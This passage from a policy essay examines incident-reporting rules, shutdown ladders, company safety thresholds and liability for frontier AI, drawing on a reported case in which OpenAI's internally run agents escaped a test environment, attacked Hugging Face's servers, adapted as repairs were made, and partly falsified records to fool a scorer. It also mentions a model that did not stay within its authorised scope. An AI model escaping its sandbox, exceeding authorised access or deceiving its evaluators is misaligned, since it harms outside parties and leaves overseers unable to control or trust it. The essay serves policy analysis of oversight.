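The mildest response is to require notification. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, by Alejandro Ortega of Apollo Research, proposes that each developer write a "national security case" before releasing a system, explaining why the system does not pose an unacceptable danger. An incident is any event that weakens a claim in that document. If a developer claims that a model cannot break into well-defended servers and the model does so, the developer would have to notify the government within 24 hours, even if the break-in did no damage. A government agency could then investigate and require all relevant developers to fix the weakness.

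This definition covers near misses and events that nobody foresaw, which a list of harms cannot do. Its weakness is that developers write the claims. A vague case is hard to contradict, so few events would count as incidents.

Whether stronger measures should be automatic depends on the kind of incident. The automatic circuit-breakers that Gruetzemacher favours suit accidents in which AI systems react to one another too fast for people to follow. They are easy to reset, because breaking the connection stops the problem. If a system is working against its operators, a quick reset gives it another chance. Officials should then escalate in deliberate steps and keep each measure in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. Circuit-breakers are politically easy to introduce, since stock markets and power grids already have them, while planned escalation needs legal authority at the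 level of national security.

The Hugging Face breach fits neither type well. The agents were not trying to overthrow anyone, but they adapted whenever OpenAI repaired something. For agents like these, the best combination is probably an automatic stop and a deliberate restart.

At the top of the ladder is an emergency shutdown of power and industry, whose own cost Gruetzemacher considers almost certain to be catastrophic. Suppose that it would kill 100 million people and that the alternative is the death of all 8 billion. Counting only lives, officials should order it if the chance that it prevents extinction is more than

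100 million / 8 billion = 1.25%

At that level, however, 79 of every 80 shutdowns would each kill 100 million people without preventing an extinction, and the 1.25% estimate would be as disputed as any other estimate of extinction risk. Gruetzemacher's requirement of extremely high confidence makes more sense as protection against bad estimates than as the result of comparing losses.

Governments can also reduce the harm a shutdown would do. Gruetzemacher suggests making supplies of food, medicine and power more resilient, and expects officials to be more willing to order a necessary shutdown if they know people will survive it. These preparations would also help in disasters unrelated to AI.

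A ladder that combines these ideas might look like this:

| Measure | Evidence needed | Who decides | Who bears most of the loss | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report within 24 hours | Any unauthorised action outside the test environment | Engineer on duty | Developer | When the investigation closes |
| Stop a test or training run | An agent reaches an outside network | Automatic | Developer | When an outside reviewer confirms the repair |
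| Restrict or withdraw a product | Credible risk to outsiders | Developer or regulator | Developer and customers | After a fixed period, unless renewed |
| Shut down cloud regions or networks | A dangerous system is running beyond its developer's reach | National government | Many unrelated businesses | When officials verify that the threat is gone |
| Shut down power and industry | Near-certain and imminent loss of human control | Highest political authority | Nearly everyone | When officials verify that the threat is gone |

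The first two measures restrict nobody outside the company, so a developer could adopt them without waiting for a law.

### Triggers in state and European law

California's Senate Bill 53, whose text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They have to report four kinds of critical safety incident:

- theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, that results in death or injury
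- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

California's AI safety law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that the legislature weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry and limited the duty to report hacking to cases of physical harm.

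Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue also have to publish a safety framework and follow it. They normally send the state a summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Even the smallest company under these duties takes in more than that in a day:

$500 million / 365 ≈ $1.4 million

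New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments signed in March brought it closer to California's law but kept a shorter deadline of 72 hours, according to a law firm's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The two laws define catastrophic risk identically (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, 2025). Only the state can enforce the act (IRMI, *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*), so a company in Hugging Face's position could not sue under it.

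Illinois took a different approach with SB 315, which KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) describes as the first law in the country to require outside safety auditors. An audit can take place before any incident, so there is no need to define one, but it depends on the auditor knowing what to look for.

Companies sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Signatories have two days to make a first report of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach (even if nobody is hurt), ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health or property.

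### Shutdown orders in the bills before Congress

The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would cover a system only if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current cloud prices, and the company offers the system to others and earns at least $500 million a year from it. As computing gets cheaper, the bill's cost threshold covers fewer models of a given size, while California's threshold, a fixed number of operations, covers more models. The bill would have the Secretary of Homeland Security update its definitions every year, which could correct the drift in its coverage.

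A covered company would have to report a covered incident within 15 days of learning of it. If the Secretary determined that an incident had occurred, he could order measures in proportion to it, from suspending an account to a full shutdown. The company could ask him to reconsider within 48 hours, and a federal appeals court could review the order, but asking him to reconsider would not suspend it. The penalty for disobeying would be up to $20 million a day, nearly 15 times what the smallest covered company earns from the system in a day.

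Orders under the bill have no expiry date, and the bill sets no conditions for ending them. It also provides no money for the department that would have to make these judgements, and no compensation for customers who lose a service.

The rival FRONTIER Act deals with some of these gaps. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a Canary Institute commentary on the version introduced in July, reports that the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It says an initial order would last 45 days and a final order 90. It adds that renewing an order would require a new finding, and that the Secretary would have to lift the order once the risk had passed. The government would carry the burden of proof. But this bill provides no money either, and it gives the new office no power to demand documents, so officials would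 have to prove such a risk using whatever the developer chose to tell them.

### Would the Hugging Face breach have counted?

| Rule | Deadline for a report | Can an official order a stop? | Does the breach qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger | No | No, according to the state |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in danger | No | Not in force at the time, and probably not |
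| EU code of practice | 2 to 15 days | Yes, under the AI Act, since August 2026 | Probably |
| AI Kill Switch Act | 15 days | Yes | Unclear |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | 72 hours | Yes, for imminent catastrophic risk | Probably for a report, not for an order |

At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Nobody had been hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion.

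It is less clear whether the clause on deception applies. It excludes only behaviour that an evaluation was designed to elicit, and ExploitGym's makers designed it to elicit hacking, not deception. However, the agents that falsified records were mostly trying to fool a scorer, and the state would also have to find that their deception showed a materially greater catastrophic risk, which people dispute. Snow's remarks came about two weeks before the investigators published their findings on the false records.

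Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) shows that New York's law uses the same wording on deception, so the answer would probably be the same under that law.

This is a serious gap in a law whose main purpose is to collect evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, describes the law as a way out of the evidence dilemma, because it makes companies disclose what they know and lets the state check their claims. The report also says California has to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. From January 2027 the state has to publish an anonymised summary of reported incidents every year, and the first one may leave out the best-known AI incident of 2026.

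The AI Kill Switch Act is harder to apply. It excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing", but defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. One could argue that the exclusion stopped applying when the agents got out, because an environment that includes Hugging Face's servers is not controlled. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and a company's lawyers would say that the agents were still being tested.

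A second doubt is that the rule covers only systems that a company offers to others. Only about 5% of the attacking agents ran on a model already on sale, so OpenAI might have had to report the behaviour of those agents but not the rest. Ortega's proposal has a similar limit, because it focuses on systems that a company has released to the public.

The FRONTIER Act would count loss of control as a reportable incident even if it did no harm. In its commentary, the Canary Institute interprets this as covering any model that breaks out of its sandbox, but would like this made explicit in the bill. Even so, the Secretary of Commerce could not have suspended the model without finding an imminent catastrophic risk.

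Shorter deadlines would have made almost no difference in July. They all start when the company discovers the incident, and OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, a week after it had ended. Under a 24-hour rule, OpenAI would have had to report by 21 July, the day it told the public. A lower reporting threshold would have helped much more. If unauthorised internet access had been reportable, a 15-day deadline running from 26 May would have required a report by 10 June, a month before the attack, and a 24-hour deadline would have required one 45 days before the attack.

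OpenAI itself now wants a broader law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's proposal to require monitoring of models in training or evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This wording describes the breach well, but it might not cover agents that only reached the internet, so it could still miss the May warnings.

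Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. Wiener was running for Congress at the time, and his claim can't be tested because Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. But SB 1047 would also have required outside audits and a way to shut models down. The veto did delay mandatory audits, which do not depend on how a law defines an incident.

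### What companies did at their own thresholds

A company's promise can cover events that a statute misses, but the company can also change its promise. Anthropic's first policy, published in 2023, committed it to pause if its models' abilities advanced faster than its safety measures. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that a new model, Claude Opus 4, had reached its threshold for help with biological weapons, so it released the model with stricter safeguards. The commitment worked, and the burden on Anthropic was moderate because it could still sell the model.

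In February 2026 Anthropic removed its unconditional promise to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. The new policy relies on published plans for safety work and regular reports on risk.

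Critics saw this as evidence that voluntary promises fail when they become burdensome. Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft, told *Time* that without fixed thresholds, danger could build up slowly and never set off an alarm.

Anthropic's reasoning is partly sound, since one company's restraint removes only some of the risk when its rivals carry on. But it already had rivals when it made the promise in 2023. The new condition is also least likely to hold in a close race, when the pressure to skimp on safety is greatest. Still, it is better for a company to publicly withdraw a promise it would not keep than to let regulators rely on it.

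In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in its Preparedness Framework. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September and began releasing the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers gets the model's full abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

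The first version of the framework, from 2023, would have stopped further development of a model that remained at Critical after safeguards. A 2025 revision allowed OpenAI to develop and release such a model if its safeguards reduced the risk enough. OpenAI therefore did not break its rule in September, but by then the rule required safeguards instead of setting a limit.

One can reasonably object that OpenAI judged for itself whether the safeguards were sufficient. Filters that refuse dangerous requests also protect mainly against misuse by customers, while the Hugging Face breach came from agents that OpenAI was running internally with those filters switched off. OpenAI's defence is that restricted access keeps the most dangerous abilities away from the public while letting selected testers use them. That is a fair answer to concerns about misuse, but it is weaker on loss of control. A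 threshold for loss of control should work more like OpenAI's later decision to shelve the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found that it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

Both companies have since announced changes that could affect who declares where a model stands against a threshold. OpenAI said in August that it would rewrite its safety rules. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators a permanent place inside the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. KTVU reported that Wiener and the legislators who wrote the New York and Illinois laws asked the companies to go further by negotiating a common framework for the pace of development and having third parties verify it.

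SB 53 gives such promises some legal force, because a large developer can be fined for not following its own framework. But the developer can rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. A company can lower its risk of a fine by promising less, so the law may encourage vague commitments unless regulators or customers insist on clear ones.

### Liability for near misses

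None of these rules covers every way AI could cause harm, which is an argument for making developers pay for whatever harm they cause and letting them work out how to avoid it. California's lawsuit against OpenAI is a step toward this kind of liability, since it does not depend on whether the breach met SB 53's definition of an incident.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that courts award punitive damages when an AI system does limited harm in a way that could easily have been much worse. The damages would be for the risk of the disaster that did not happen, because some disasters would be too large for any company to pay for afterward.

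Suppose that each test of a certain kind has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster that costs $1 trillion, and a 1 in 50 chance of a near miss. The expected loss from the disaster is $100 million per test. To make the developer bear that loss through near misses alone, the damages for each one have to be

$100 million / (1/50) = $5 billion

In 10,000 such tests there would be one disaster and 200 near misses, and 200 payments of $5 billion add up to the $1 trillion. The payments would average $100 million a test, so a developer that could prevent the problem by spending $50 million a test on isolation would save money by doing so, and a regulator would not have to choose a threshold.

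The damages are hard to set because they depend on the 1 in 10,000 estimate. If that estimate could be nine times too high or too low, the right sum is anywhere from about $560 million to $45 billion. American courts also usually require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, a condition Weil would relax. The Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the actual loss. If the breach did $100 million of harm, nine times that would be $900 million, less than a fifth of the $5 billion.

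Hanson, who prefers liability to early regulation, avoids the probability with a formula. In *Foom Liability* (2023) he suggests that the owner of an AI system that does harm should pay

damages = (M + H) × F^N

where H is the harm to the victims, M and F are numbers fixed in advance, and N counts how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm. The signs include deception, poor monitoring by the owner, self-improvement, a wide range of tasks, and taking other people's property.

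Suppose M is $10 million, F is 2, and the breach did $100 million of harm. If a court found four of the signs, perhaps agency, deception, poor monitoring and theft of data, OpenAI would owe 110 × 2^4 million dollars, or about $1.8 billion. If the court found only agency and theft of data, it would owe $440 million. It is much easier for judges to decide whether agents deceived someone than to estimate the chance of extinction, so this version seems more practical than Weil's. Someone still has to choose M and F, though, and that involves an unstated judgement about how likely a disaster is.

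Either kind of liability would give a developer a strong reason to hide near misses. A company in OpenAI's position that faced a $5 billion bill might never have told Hugging Face whose agents had attacked it. As the Canary Institute's commentary points out, people in aviation who promptly report a near miss almost always escape discipline, so regulators learn about problems before they cause a crash. A legislature could encourage similar reporting by sharply cutting damages for a developer that reports an incident within 24 hours and raising them for one that conceals it.

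Liability also depends on someone being harmed. As far as OpenAI knew, the agents that got online in May had harmed nobody, so no one would have had grounds to sue, and outsiders would still have found out only through a duty to report.
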